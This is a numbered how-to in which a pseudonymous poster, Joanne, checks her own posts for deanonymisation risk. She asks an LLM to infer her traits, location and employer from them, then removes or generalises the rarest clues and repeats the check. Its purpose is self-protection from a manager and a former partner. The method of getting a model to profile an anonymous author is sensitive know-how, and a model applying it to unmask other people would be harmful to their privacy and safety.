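1. Joanne lists the observers who worry her, what each already knows and what each must not find out. Her manager knows the rota and must not learn that the account is hers. Her former partner knows her habits and must not learn when her house is empty.
2. She searches for her current handle, her old ones and a few distinctive phrases from her posts, in a private browsing window and without adding her real name.
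3. She copies the posts that each observer can see into a new chat, without her name. She asks the model to guess the author's traits, location and employer, to say how confident it is, and to quote the words behind each guess. She also asks for guesses it isn't sure about.
4. She adds clues that aren't in the posts, such as those in her profile, pictures and contact details. One volunteer in the dossier study gave away his home address through an email domain that encoded his street and house number.
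5. She estimates how many people fit each clue and starts with the rarest. For the manager, her sister's wedding comes first, because the broken lift fits everyone on nights.
6. She deletes each clue that she doesn't need and makes the others more general. She then looks for the same clue in older posts and on her other accounts, since changing one copy achieves little if another stays online.
7. She repeats the third step in a new chat, if possible with a different model. If it still finds a trait she wanted to hide, she goes back to the words it quotes. Even if it finds nothing, she should repeat the check every few months, because new posts add clues, and whenever a much stronger model comes out.
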